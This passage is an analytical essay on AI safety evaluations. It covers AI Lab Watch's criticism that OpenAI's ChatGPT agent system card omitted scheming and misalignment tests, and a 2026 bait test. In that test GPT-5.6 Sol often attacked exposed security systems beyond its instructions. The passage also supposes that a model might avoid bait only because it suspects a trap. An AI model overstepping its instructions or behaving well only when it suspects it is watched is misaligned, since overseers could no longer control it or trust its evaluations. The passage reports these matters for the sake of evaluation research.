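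AI Lab Watch found this gap in the July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent. OpenAI had described its biological safeguards at length but, according to AI Lab Watch, said nothing about misalignment. It had tested earlier models for their ability to scheme and tendency to act against instructions, but apparently did not repeat those tests on ChatGPT agent. AI Lab Watch also complained that OpenAI's plan seemed to require safeguards against misalignment once a model became autonomous enough, but the company did not seem to measure autonomy.

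The criticism was fair because the product's main new feature was its ability to act on a user's behalf. The release also shows how attention can shift within a single launch, since OpenAI did its most detailed safety work on the category it had just rated High. But one system card isn't enough to establish that the biology work caused the omission, because OpenAI might have skipped the misalignment tests anyway.

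OpenAI has done more since then, partly through its cybersecurity tests. In the hacking exercises of the 2026 bait test, GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked the exposed security systems, and Astra did not. The test measured whether a model would overstep its instructions as well as how well it could hack. But it measured only behavior, and a model could have avoided the bait simply because it suspected a trap.
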